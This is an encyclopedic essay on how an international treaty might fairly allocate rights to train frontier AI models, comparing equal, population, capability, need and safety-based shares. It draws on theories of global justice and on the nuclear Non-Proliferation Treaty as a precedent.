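# Distributive justice principles for allocating frontier AI development rights

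## What would be shared out, and five rules for sharing it

Distributive justice is the part of political philosophy that deals with who should get what when there is not enough for everyone. It usually concerns income, land, medical care and public office. A newer subject is permission to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. Companies train these systems by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, over weeks or months, to fit a model to its data. If governments agreed by treaty to limit such training, they would also have to agree on who may still do it.

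No regime for allocating frontier AI licences exists. Some people would grant no licences, because they think nobody can yet build more powerful systems safely. Others oppose licensing because they expect it to slow useful work and protect the companies already in the lead. The question of fair shares arises under a regime that allows some frontier training and forbids the rest. Few writers have addressed it directly, and many of the arguments come from other fields in which states have divided something scarce or dangerous, such as radio frequencies, carbon emissions and nuclear technology.

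### The development right

A development right, or licence, is permission under an international regime to train an AI system above a set threshold. The threshold is usually an amount of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), draft AI treaties forbid training above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

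Compute makes a convenient unit because inspectors can measure it and suppliers can withhold it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* lists several reasons. Frontier training needs a great deal of compute, large data centres are hard to hide, and chips, unlike algorithms, cannot be copied in seconds. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, also makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The brief outlines a possible licensing scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the computers would check the notification before granting access, and only certified developers from participating countries would get large amounts of compute.

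A licence of this kind need not be scarce. A country gives a driving licence to everyone who passes the test, and each one issued leaves no fewer for others. Licences become scarce when the regime also limits the world total, for example to a set number of training runs a year or a set number of operations. There are reasons for such a limit that testing individual developers would not address. One is to slow development. In *AI 2040*, a scenario recommended by the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. A delay that long would have to hold back competent developers along with careless ones. Another reason is supervision, since inspectors can watch twenty runs more closely than two hundred.

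Demand would soon exceed a tight limit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025. From current trends, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. If a treaty allowed twenty training runs a year, developers without a place would pay for one. The permission would then have a price, in addition to the cost of chips, electricity and staff, and getting it free would be close to getting money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes state-issued permits for compute in its survey of ways to redistribute income.

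The regime would also have to settle who can hold the right:

- A state could hold it, and either train a model in a public laboratory or pass the right on to a company.
- A company could hold it directly. This is simple for developers, but treaties bind states, and a company can move its headquarters or merge with another.
- A company could hold it under the sponsorship of a state, which would vouch for the company, supervise it and answer for its breaches. Companies that explore the deep seabed for minerals work under an arrangement like this.

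The choice matters in AI because the developer, the chips and the territory often belong to different parties. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* shows that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer from one country may therefore train a model in a second country on chips owned by a company from a third. If licences go to states, the treaty has to specify which of the three countries' shares the training counts against.

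### Developing, benefiting and deciding

A state can have any one of three rights without the other two: the right to develop frontier AI systems, the right to a share of their benefits, and the right to vote on the rules. Debates about fair access to AI often conflate these rights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a careful survey of chips as a policy tool, combines two of them by listing the redistribution of "AI development and deployment" as a single aim.

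A country can benefit from frontier AI without developing it, because one training run can serve the whole world. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but the cost of training it does not. A country with no licence could still receive cheap access, a share of the fees that licence holders pay, or a copy of the trained model. A regime could also ration use without restricting development. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a yearly limit, with tradable allowances, on the compute that companies use to run models for consumers, and no limit on training.

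Access is weaker than a licence, though. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency and weakness. If a state relies on foreign models, the supplier can cut the service, copy sensitive data or keep back the best versions, but if the state avoids them, it may fall behind in its economy and defence. They argue for a joint project among middle-sized economies, but their concern about dependency applies to any benefit that a supplier can withdraw, regardless of the case for that project. Access is still better than a licence for many states. A country that has neither the chips nor the engineers to train a frontier model gains nothing from permission to do so, but may gain a lot from a guaranteed supply.

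Votes on a licensing regime's rules could be shared out separately from the licences. The regime could let only three states train frontier systems but let every state vote on the threshold, the size of the budget and the safety test. It could give each state one vote, as the UN General Assembly does with its 193 members, or weight the votes, as the International Monetary Fund does mainly by its members' financial quotas. Even a country with no interest in building AI would have reason to want a vote, because an accident or an attack with a frontier system could harm people far from the state that licensed it. The votes would also affect the value of a licence, since a majority could later shrink the budget.

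### Five allocation principles

An allocation principle is a rule for deciding whose claim to a scarce right counts, and for how much. States have already applied versions of the five principles below to other goods. The principles differ in whether the claimant is a state, a person, a current owner, a person in need or a competent supervisor. The choice among them depends partly on whether duties of distributive justice cross borders. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) reports that many theorists think they do, on the ground that global institutions already bind everyone. In the formulas, *B* is the world's training compute budget for one year.

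Under equal shares per state, each of *N* states gets *B*/*N*. The rule requires only a list of members. It ignores size, so Nauru, with about 12,000 people, gets as much as China, with 1.4 billion. A federation that joined as ten separate members would get ten shares.

Under population shares, a state with *p* of the world's *P* people gets *B* × *p*/*P*. The claim belongs to each person, and the government holds it on that person's behalf. Splitting or merging states doesn't change the total share their people receive. A weakness is that the rule does not require governments to pass anything on to their people.

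Sharing by existing capability gives each state a share in proportion to the AI compute it already has, so a state with *c* of the world's AI compute *C* gets *B* × *c*/*C*. This is a form of grandfathering, which gives rights to present holders or users in proportion to what they hold or use. The date of the count is critical. If negotiators announced that shares would depend on the compute each state owned in three years' time, the treaty would speed up the race it was meant to slow, because every state that could afford chips would have a reason to buy them now.

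The formula for need combines the number of people in a state with the depth of their poverty, measured against an income line *L*. For a state with income per person *y* below the line, the shortfall *g* is (*L* − *y*)/*L*; for a state at or above the line, *g* is zero. Each state then gets *B* × *pg*/*S*, where *S* is the sum of *pg* over all states. Suppose the line is $20,000 and two invented countries have 100 million people each. The country with an income of $5,000 per person has a shortfall of 0.75 and the one with $15,000 has a shortfall of 0.25, so the poorer country gets three times as much. A regime could instead measure need by gaps in health care or in access to computing, which would change the ranking of states.

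The last principle is safety competence, the demonstrated ability of a developer and its supervising state to prevent serious harm from the systems trained. States take a test, and if *k* of them pass, each gets *B*/*k* and the rest get nothing. The test determines only which states may train. The equal split is a separate assumption, and negotiators could just as well divide the budget by population among the states that pass.

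### An illustrative budget of twenty runs

Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty allows 10²⁸ FLOP of frontier training a year worldwide, and that one frontier run takes 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The budget would then cover twenty runs a year. The run size is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. It was Epoch's largest published estimate as of September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited it, and a 2026 Epoch summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Larger runs may well have taken place, because developers often keep these figures secret. Epoch also warns that its estimate rests largely on vague public statements by xAI.

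That is a tight budget, which would leave about 3% of the world's AI compute for frontier training. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, so twenty such runs would take about 4.9 billion hours. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's AI chips were equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, which could provide about 150 billion hours a year. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, the site could use up the whole world's budget in a little over two months.

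The table gives the number of runs for three states under each rule. The last column counts the complete runs that states could carry out without a partner.

| Rule | India | China | United States | Complete runs by single states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, 193 states | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Population | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Existing compute (US 75%, China 15%, EU 5%) | under 1 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
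| Need, with the line at world average income | over 3.5 | about 0 | 0 | depends on the income measure |
| Safety competence, five states certified | 4 or 0 | 4 or 0 | 4 or 0 | 20 |

If every state got an equal share, each would have about 5.2×10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of a run, and none could train a frontier model by itself. Dividing by population would give each person roughly 35 minutes on one H100. This works only slightly better, because a state needs 5% of the world's people to get one run, and only India and China have that many. Permission for the other fourteen runs would be split into fractions among more than 190 governments.

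The figure of fifteen runs for the United States assumes that it holds 75% of the world's AI compute. That percentage comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which examined a dataset of 500 machines and found 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. Abecassis and colleagues apply these percentages to the whole world and add 5% for the European Union, which leaves one run for some 160 other states to share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later used customs and production records and found that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which would give them fourteen runs and two. If compute were counted by owner instead, China would get one run, because Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

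China's share under the same principle therefore varies from one run to three. The 5% excludes chips smuggled into China in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate of these is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, around a third of all the compute in China. A regime that rewarded existing capability would have to decide whether to count them. Counting them would let China gain from having evaded American law, but excluding them would mean that American law had determined China's share under an international treaty.

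The need rule has a similar weakness. The United States gets nothing under any line near the world average, but China's income per person is close to that average, so a small change in the line, or in how statisticians compare prices between countries, would change whether China qualifies for a share.

Under the safety competence rule, each state's share depends on how many states pass certification. Five states would get four runs each, two would get ten each, and forty would get half a run each. If more than twenty passed, no state's share would cover a frontier model, which is an odd outcome for a rule meant to encourage states to become competent.

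### Why a fraction of a run is worth so little

A training run produces one model, whose parameters the developer adjusts together. A tenth of the compute produces a complete but less capable model, not a tenth of a frontier model. A small share of wheat or money is still useful in proportion to its size, but a small share of a frontier run is not enough to produce the frontier model that makes the right valuable.

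Saving up its share would not help a state much. It could save its yearly tenth for ten years and then train one model, but by then other developers would have had ten years of practice. It also could not spread a single run across those years using a few chips, because Epoch AI finds economic reasons to keep runs below about nine months. Even then, one run would not be enough for a development programme, because developers also need compute for experiments, and Abecassis and colleagues stress that staying at the frontier takes continuous research.

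Someone might object that 5.2×10²⁵ FLOP is still a significant amount of compute, since it exceeds the 10²⁵ that leading models had reached by 2023, and that compute is only a rough guide to quality. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers). OpenAI's large GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, and in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

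The objection is right that a small share can produce a useful system, but that only weakly supports treating the small share as a right. If the treaty's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, anyone may train a model of half that size without a licence, so a licence for it adds nothing. If better methods bring dangerous abilities within reach of smaller runs, the regime has to lower its threshold, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect, and it would presumably cut the budget too. The minimum size of a frontier run would change, but a share below that minimum would still be too small for one.

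Money is a further obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, and Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion, on a computing cluster worth over $20 billion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that if costs rise to hundreds of billions of dollars, that trend alone will leave very few actors able to train frontier models. Most states could not afford to use even a full licence, so a small share, such as a tenth of one, would have value only if its holder could trade it, pool it or exchange it for something else.

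Trade is the simplest of these to picture. If, for example, permission for one run sold for $1 billion, equal shares would bring each state about $104 million a year, which is over $8,000 per inhabitant of Nauru and about seven cents per Indian. Shares based on population would bring about $2.40 per person everywhere. The choice of principle therefore matters much more for who gets paid than for who trains, because the permits would go to whoever had the chips and the money, mostly the same American companies as before. A state that wanted its own laboratory would give up its chance of one by selling its share. If the regime were meant to promote safety, it would also have to restrict sales to developers who had passed the test, which would reduce the number of buyers and lower the price.

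Pooling shares lets more countries keep the capacity to build. Ten equal shares make one training run. The 27 members of the European Union together would have 2.8 runs and the 54 African members of the UN would have 5.6, while the United States would have a tenth of a run. The proposal by Abecassis and colleagues applies the same logic without a treaty. Middle-sized economies would combine their chips, researchers and data because none of them can afford the fixed cost alone. But a pool of ten governments has to agree on what to train, where to put the computers and who may use the result. Questions about benefits and votes that the global treaty had settled or avoided would come up again inside the pool.

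A state could also give up its share in return for money, technology, a stronger vote or access to the finished models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an arrangement in which chips go first, and at some point perhaps exclusively, to one project led by the United States and its allies, while other developers train smaller models or build on models from developers above them in the chain. Countries outside the project could gain a lot from this. But a state would give up its claim on the day it joins, while the access it gets in return would depend on how the licence holders behave for years afterwards.

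## What theories of global justice say about a right to develop AI

A state can give up a claim to train frontier AI only if it has one, and whether it does depends partly on an old disagreement about how far impartiality extends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice*, some liberals apply impartiality only within a nation, whose members may favour one another over strangers. This view leads to statism. Other liberals hold that the accident of citizenship should not affect anyone's share, which leads to cosmopolitanism.

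A theory of global justice needs a ground, meaning a fact about people that gives them claims on one another. Some philosophers think being human is enough, while others look for a shared practice such as a state or a trading system. Both sides accept that all people have equal moral worth, but Risse (2011), in *Global Justice*, points out that equal worth doesn't by itself entitle people to equal shares of anything. Most of these theories concern poverty, trade and natural resources, so anyone who applies them to AI licences has to infer the result.

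### Rawls: assistance up to a threshold

John Rawls argued that inequalities within a society should benefit its worst-off members, which is known as the difference principle. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he declined to apply it between societies. He held that well-off peoples must help "burdened societies", which lack the resources, skills or political traditions to sustain decent institutions. This duty ends once a society can manage its own affairs, even if it remains much poorer than others. As Risse explains, Rawls does not count this duty as distributive justice.

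Rawls illustrates the cut-off with two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, the other prefers a quieter life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. He thinks it would be wrong to tax the first for the benefit of the second, because both chose freely. The same reasoning would protect the first country's existing capability if it had built data centres. The cut-off would also shrink the shares that states get for need. India would get a large share if need meant having an income below the world average, but for Rawls it means lacking the capacity for decent self-government, which India, a large democracy, probably has.

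The example assumes that both countries could have taken either path. If a country was blocked from buying chips, as the United States has done to China, it did not choose its position. A licensing treaty would also prevent the quiet country from changing its mind later and training AI models.

Rawls's method may be more useful here than his cut-off. He asks what terms representatives of peoples would accept if they did not know their own people's size or strength. A representative who could be speaking for either the United States or Nauru would have reason to reject grandfathering, because most peoples own almost no AI compute. She might still agree to let a few safe developers do all the training, if the treaty guaranteed everyone else access and protection from accidents.

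### Beitz and Pogge: one world economy

Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), keeps Rawls's method but applies it to the whole world. Trade, investment and the bodies that regulate them distribute large benefits and burdens across borders, so he thinks the difference principle should govern them too. Risse describes the objection that rich countries may deserve the advantages they get from better organisation or technology. Beitz replies that these advantages are morally arbitrary, like inborn talent.

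That reply is weak against an engineer's claim to the chip she spent years designing, but much stronger against the claim that all Americans should have a larger share because some American companies own a lot of chips. Most Americans had no part in the work, and a child born in Lagos had no chance to take part. The claim about all Americans is the relevant one here because licences would go to states, or to companies that states sponsor.

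Beitz's global difference principle still permits unequal licences whenever the inequality improves the position of the world's worst-off people. If three competent laboratories could produce more benefit at less risk than twenty, and the poorest people received enough of that benefit, the principle would favour the three. Population shares would then be a starting point from which negotiators could depart with good reason.

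*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* notes that Beitz also wants fair equality of opportunity to apply worldwide. If a licence is more like a public office than like income, this principle would require the regime to open its safety test to every state and help poorer states train the engineers and inspectors they need to pass it.

Beitz's argument covers only people who take part in the world economy, but Simon Caney's also covers people outside it. Risse reports Caney's thought experiment about two economies that have no contact, one rich and one poor. Caney compares two people with the same abilities and needs, one in each economy, and sees no fair reason for one to have more. On his view, people's claims exist before any treaty or trade.

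Thomas Pogge starts from the duty not to harm, which most statists also accept. He argues that rich states break this duty by imposing a global order that foreseeably keeps many people poor when a feasible alternative would not. One of his examples is the international resource privilege, which lets whoever controls a country sell its oil or minerals and keep the money. Tradable equal shares of AI development rights would create a similar privilege, because each government would control the income from selling its share. A general who seized power in a small state would gain control of that income.

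Pogge would judge a licensing treaty against other possible treaties. In his view, choosing a treaty that left poor people worse off than an equally safe alternative would wrong them, even if they were still better off than with no treaty. Their complaint would mostly be about their share of the benefits, since people who lack basic needs such as clean water have little use for a permit to train AI models.

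### Resources, trade and national effort

Risse argues in *On Global Justice* (2012) that humanity collectively owns the earth. He reasons that nobody made land, water or minerals and everybody needs them, so each person has an equal claim to the opportunity to meet basic needs from them. This argument is hard to extend to AI. A data centre's owners might owe other people a fee for the land, water and metals it uses, but most of a model's value comes from chip designs, software and training methods, which people made.

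The resource argument might still apply to permission to train, which no developer made. A treaty would create that permission by deciding how much dangerous training the world can tolerate. This limit is somewhat like the atmosphere's limited capacity for greenhouse gases, which some philosophers would divide equally per person. But the danger of a training run depends on who carries it out, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Someone who treated the tolerable amount of training as common property would therefore have to divide up risk instead of FLOP. A careful developer could then do more training with the same share, which makes the resource argument similar to the principle of safety competence.

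Aaron James argues in *Fairness in Practice* (2012) that countries should gain equally from trade, after adjustments for such things as population and level of development, unless unequal gains favour poor countries. A country's gain is the difference between how well it does with trade and how well it would do without it. Frontier AI depends on trade, since its chips come mainly from Taiwan and its customers live around the world. The case for sharing the value of the licences is even stronger, because their price would result from every state's agreement to restrict training. Countries would share that value whoever did the training, and James's theory gives little guidance on who should do it.

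David Miller is more sympathetic to countries that are ahead. In *Justice for Earthlings*, he argues that principles of justice are rooted in particular social contexts, and that national boundaries make global justice different from justice within a country. His *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) adds that nations can be responsible for what they gain and lose through their own decisions. In his view, everyone is entitled to a minimum of basic rights, and above that minimum a nation may keep what it has earned through its choices. A country that funded good universities and cheap electricity could use this argument to defend its lead in AI.

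It is hard to say how much of a nation's lead in AI is its own work when Taiwanese factories make the chips and many of the researchers grew up abroad. Because responsibility covers losses as well as gains, a state that claimed licences as the reward for national effort would have to accept liability for accidents, including those that harm people in other countries.

### Would a licensing regime create duties of justice?

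The best-known argument for statism comes from Thomas Nagel's "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005). Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, summarize his thesis as "there is no justice outside the state." Nagel accepts a duty to help people who are starving, but thinks citizens can demand equality only from their own state. Mráz (2010), in *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, identifies two conditions in Nagel's view, that a political authority coerces people and that those people share responsibility for the effects. Citizens meet both because the state binds them by law and claims to act in their name.

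Nagel could deny that a licensing regime would create the relation he requires, even though it would force people not to train AI models. For states that join, he could say that membership is voluntary, as he does for the World Trade Organization (WTO). If members cut off chip supplies to states that stay out, or imposed sanctions on them, the coercion would be plain, but the regime would not be acting in those states' name. Nagel treats border controls in the same way. A state enforces them against foreigners without asking foreigners to accept its laws, so he thinks it does not owe them the justification it owes its citizens.

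This has the odd result that the less say a regime gave outsiders, the less it would owe them. If three powers shut down everyone else's data centres by force, they would owe the rest of the world no fair share, but a treaty body that gave every state a vote and claimed to act for humanity might owe them one. Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, objects that a highwayman has to justify himself even though he does not claim to rob people in their own name. Nagel might accept the result, since he expected fairer global institutions to develop out of unjust ones that powerful states had built for themselves.

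Valentini defines coercion more broadly. One agent coerces another if it foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial constraints on the other's freedom, compared with the freedom the other would have without its intervention. A system of rules is coercive if it constrains people in the same way, compared with the freedom they would have without that system. Neither definition requires a threat. She tests both on the WTO. An invitation to join gives a developing country another option. But the country joins because the dominance of the WTO's standards would leave it worse off outside, and the system of rules as a whole may leave it less free than another system would. A country that joined an AI treaty because members controlled the supply of chips would be in a similar position, and its signature would be weak evidence that the terms were fair.

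Her requirement that the constraint be non-trivial could awkwardly favour states that would otherwise be able to train a frontier model soon. A ban would take the most freedom from them and very little from Nauru, which has no prospect of training one. If the regime owed people justification or compensation in proportion to the freedom they lost, Japan would have a much stronger claim than Chad, and the result would resemble grandfathering. The gap would narrow over a longer period, as countries grew richer. It would also narrow if the comparison included the dependence on licence holders that the rules would create.

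Valentini grants that people will disagree about which alternatives to compare a system with. She thinks this seldom matters, because almost any alternative would leave someone freer, and that person is owed a justification. But coercion that needs justifying may still be just, so her argument does not tell negotiators how to divide licences. For trade, she suggests greater accountability and smaller differences in bargaining power. In an AI treaty, these proposals would mean votes and a fair procedure more than a fixed number of training runs.

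Safety could justify much of the coercion involved in restricting AI development. Liberals accept coercion that protects everyone's freedom, and preventing a catastrophe protects outsiders too. This explains why a regime may forbid dangerous training, but not why the states still allowed to train should keep the profits.

### A universal claim to benefit

Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh deal with those profits in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, published in July 2026. They claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, which they define as those that can transform many parts of life and do great good. They contrast the Chamberlen family of surgeons, who kept obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births, with Volvo, which let other car makers use its three-point seat belt without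 paying royalties.

They give five arguments, and concede something on each:

- Human rights. The Universal Declaration includes a right to share in scientific advancement, and people in severe need have a claim to technology that is the best feasible way to help them. The authors accept that AI is not yet necessary for most human rights, and that this claim ends once basic needs are met.
- Beneficence. Someone who can do enormous good at little cost ought to do it. Frontier AI is expensive, but the authors think the cost is small relative to the possible gain. They admit that philosophers who care about absolute costs may disagree.
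- Luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Spreading technology could make life chances fairer, although some critics deny that unfairness alone creates duties.
- Shared knowledge. AI developers rely on centuries of science and on public investment, so they owe something back. Robert Nozick argued that people need not pay for benefits they passively receive, but developers collect and use public knowledge on an industrial scale. The authors concede that not everyone may have contributed. Since nobody can trace all the contributions, they recommend sharing with everyone.
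- Global institutions. The world economy binds people who never agreed to it, and its current rules harm many of them. Technology is one means of repair. States may have the main duty, but the authors extend it to developers when states fail to act.

The arguments overlap, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on their combined weight. They allow inventors a larger return and reject only a right to exclusive benefit. This position is reasonable, but it leaves open how large everyone else's share should be, which negotiators would argue about most.

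Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish the claim to benefit from AI from a right to a say in how people govern it. They think people probably have a right to a say, but do not argue for it. Their conclusion gives even less support to a right to develop AI. They care whether people actually benefit and leave the method open, mentioning free access, public services and a trust that would pay out part of the returns from AI. If a clinic in Malawi gets an excellent medical model that a company trained in Texas, its patients have received the kind of benefit the argument demands. For technologies that can also do great harm, they accept limits on sharing knowledge and suggest providing tools and services instead.

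The right to share in scientific advancement includes taking part in research, but scientists can do that without their government having a frontier laboratory.

The five arguments therefore set a condition for every allocation principle but don't determine which one to adopt. For example, a grandfathered regime could meet the condition by paying out generously, while equal shares could violate it if governments kept the proceeds.

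The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop, 2026) applies this idea to a small publicly funded quantum computer, whose time a host can divide among many users. A frontier training run is of little use if divided, so a regime could hold a weighted lottery for whole runs, as Broome has suggested for indivisible goods, or give weaker claimants money or access instead of a run.

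### Self-determination and dependence on a supplier

The strongest case for a right to develop AI rests on political independence. If frontier AI came to do much of the work of a country's hospitals, courts and army, a foreign supplier would have power over the government because it could withdraw the service. A people with a right to govern itself would need control over the systems it governed with, and building them would be the surest way to get it.

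The republican tradition defines freedom as the absence of arbitrary power, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could change his mind. By the same reasoning, a country that depended on a foreign supplier for AI would be subject to arbitrary power even if the supplier were generous. Miller does not object to inequality as such, but he also worries about inequalities that let one nation dominate another.

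The argument is weakest where it moves from a state's need to control AI to a right to develop it. A state might get enough control by running a copy of the model on its own chips, using several competing suppliers, or holding a share in a joint laboratory. States already depend on foreign aircraft and medicines without claiming a right to manufacture them. Defenders can reply that no aircraft maker could disrupt every public service at once, and that a copied model soon falls behind newer ones.

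Even if they are right, twenty runs a year are too few to give each of 193 states its own programme. A licence for one state would make that state more independent but not its neighbours, which might come to depend on it. The argument therefore supports pooled development, with enforceable guarantees of supply, better than it supports national licences.

### Catastrophic risk

Some people would reject the search for fair shares. They would argue that people have a right to do only what is permissible, and that nobody may expose billions of people to a serious chance of death without their agreement. On this view, nobody is entitled to a share of reckless AI training, just as nobody is entitled to a share of reckless driving. A licence would certify that a particular training run is safe enough.

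Societies accept some imposed risks. They let planes fly over houses, for example, because the risk is small and most people gain from air travel. Frontier training might someday qualify on the same terms, but one careless developer could greatly increase the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty training runs take place each year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk is about 0.2%. If a developer whose run has a 1 in 50 chance replaces one of the twenty, the yearly risk rises elevenfold, to about 2.2%. Nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably today, which is a reason for caution.

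The objection defeats any claim to train unsafely, including claims based on population, need or equal statehood, and those of the current leaders. If no developer can show that its training is safe enough, training should be banned, including in the United States and China. If ten states can, the regime still has to divide the runs among them, and safety is no reason to prefer the richest. People in the other states would still bear part of the risk. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention, without developing the point, that people exposed to risk may be owed compensation. Those people would also have a good case for a vote on how much risk is acceptable.

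### Sovereign equality

Sovereign equality is a ground for equal shares per state that does not depend on distributive justice. Article 2 of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", which means that they have equal legal status. Each state can make treaties, and none may bind another without its consent. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that a small republic is as sovereign as a powerful kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant.

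International law now gives every state, rich or poor, the same freedom to train AI. A treaty that reserved this freedom for three named states would turn a difference in wealth into a difference in legal status. This helps explain why a government might insist on a right to a tenth of a training run, even if it could never use that share. It is also a reply to the objection that equal shares would give Nauru as much as China, because a state's legal status does not depend on its population.

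Equal status does not require equal amounts, however. A safety test that any state may take treats states as legal equals, and so does a formula that gives each the same amount per inhabitant. States can also agree to unequal rights, as UN members did when they accepted five permanent seats with a veto on the Security Council. A small state can therefore ask for something in return for its consent. If it refused every offer, the states that had joined could not use consent to justify stopping it from training models, and would have to rely on the danger to everyone else.

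## Existing capability: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the best-known case of states giving up a dangerous technology in return for something else. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons, and every other member promised never to acquire any. The treaty divided countries by existing capability alone, since the five were those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

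### How the treaty divides the right

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (full text from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs) allocates nuclear-weapon status by date. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that condition. China first tested a bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff. India first tested one in 1974, so it still does not count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

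Five other articles contain the main duties and rights:

- Article I: the five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear state to make them.
- Article II: the other members may not make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.
- Article III: the other members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material, to check that none of it goes into weapons. These inspections are called safeguards.
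- Article IV: every member keeps an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members that can help others to do so must help.
- Article VI: all members must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The non-nuclear states accepted Articles II and III in return for Articles IV and VI. Their duties are firmer than those of the five nuclear-weapon states. A non-nuclear state must bring its inspection agreement into force within eighteen months of starting to negotiate it, and the IAEA then checks whether it complies. Article VI has no deadline, and no agency checks whether the five are disarming.

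Article V added an early form of benefit sharing. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. The article promised non-nuclear states such explosions at the lowest possible price, with no charge for research and development. Interest faded and the promise was never fulfilled, but an AI treaty could use the same pricing rule for access to finished models.

The NPT's rule is cruder than allocation in proportion to capability. It gave China, with a handful of bombs, the same status as the United States, which had tens of thousands, and it put no ceiling on how many weapons any of the five nuclear-weapon states could build. An AI treaty on this pattern would name the states that may train frontier models and let them train as many as they liked. It might stop frontier training from spreading to new countries, but it would not slow the countries already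 doing it.

### The case for the rule

When serious negotiations started in 1965, nobody could force the United States or the Soviet Union to disarm. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the two rivals had formed a tacit partnership to limit the spread of the bomb, and a treaty that took away their own arsenals would have lost the support of both. The capability rule required them to give up very little, and it gave them a reason to press their allies to join. Negotiators of an AI treaty would similarly need the United States and China, which have most of the chips, to consent to any limit.

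The second argument is that the rule stopped further spread. Asterisk cites a forecast by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built them, though South Africa later dismantled its own. The other four never did. President Kennedy had feared that 25 countries might have the bomb within a decade, but today nine do.

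The treaty doesn't fully explain this. Joseph Nye, a political scientist and former American defence official, wrote in the Taipei Times (2005) that American promises to defend allies were one reason the bomb did not spread as widely as Kennedy expected. Japan and West Germany both had such a promise. A licensing regime that copied the treaty without offering excluded states comparable protection might not restrain them as well.

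Nye also gives a moral defence of unequal possession. He thinks countries could accept it impartially if the holders kept the weapons for self-defence, took special steps to avoid using them, helped to preserve the independence of other states, and reduced their arsenals as political conditions allowed. He argues that a government that wants a bomb can't claim the decision is its own affair, because people in other countries would also face risks such as accidents, theft by terrorists and neighbours building their own bombs in response.

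Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, is more dismissive of the complaint about fairness. In *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011), he argues that if nuclear weapons endanger civilisation, it hardly matters whether they are distributed fairly, and an unfair outcome that prevents catastrophe is a good one. Letting more countries have the weapons would make the world fairer but also more dangerous.

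That is a good reason to keep the number of holders small, but it doesn't justify choosing the first five countries to explode a nuclear bomb over, for example, the five with the best record of handling dangerous materials. Ford accepts that whether anyone should have nuclear weapons is a real moral question. His argument supports the original five only on the ground that nobody could remove them, which is a fact about power. Other defences of rewarding past use come mostly from the debate about carbon emissions.

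### The cut-off date

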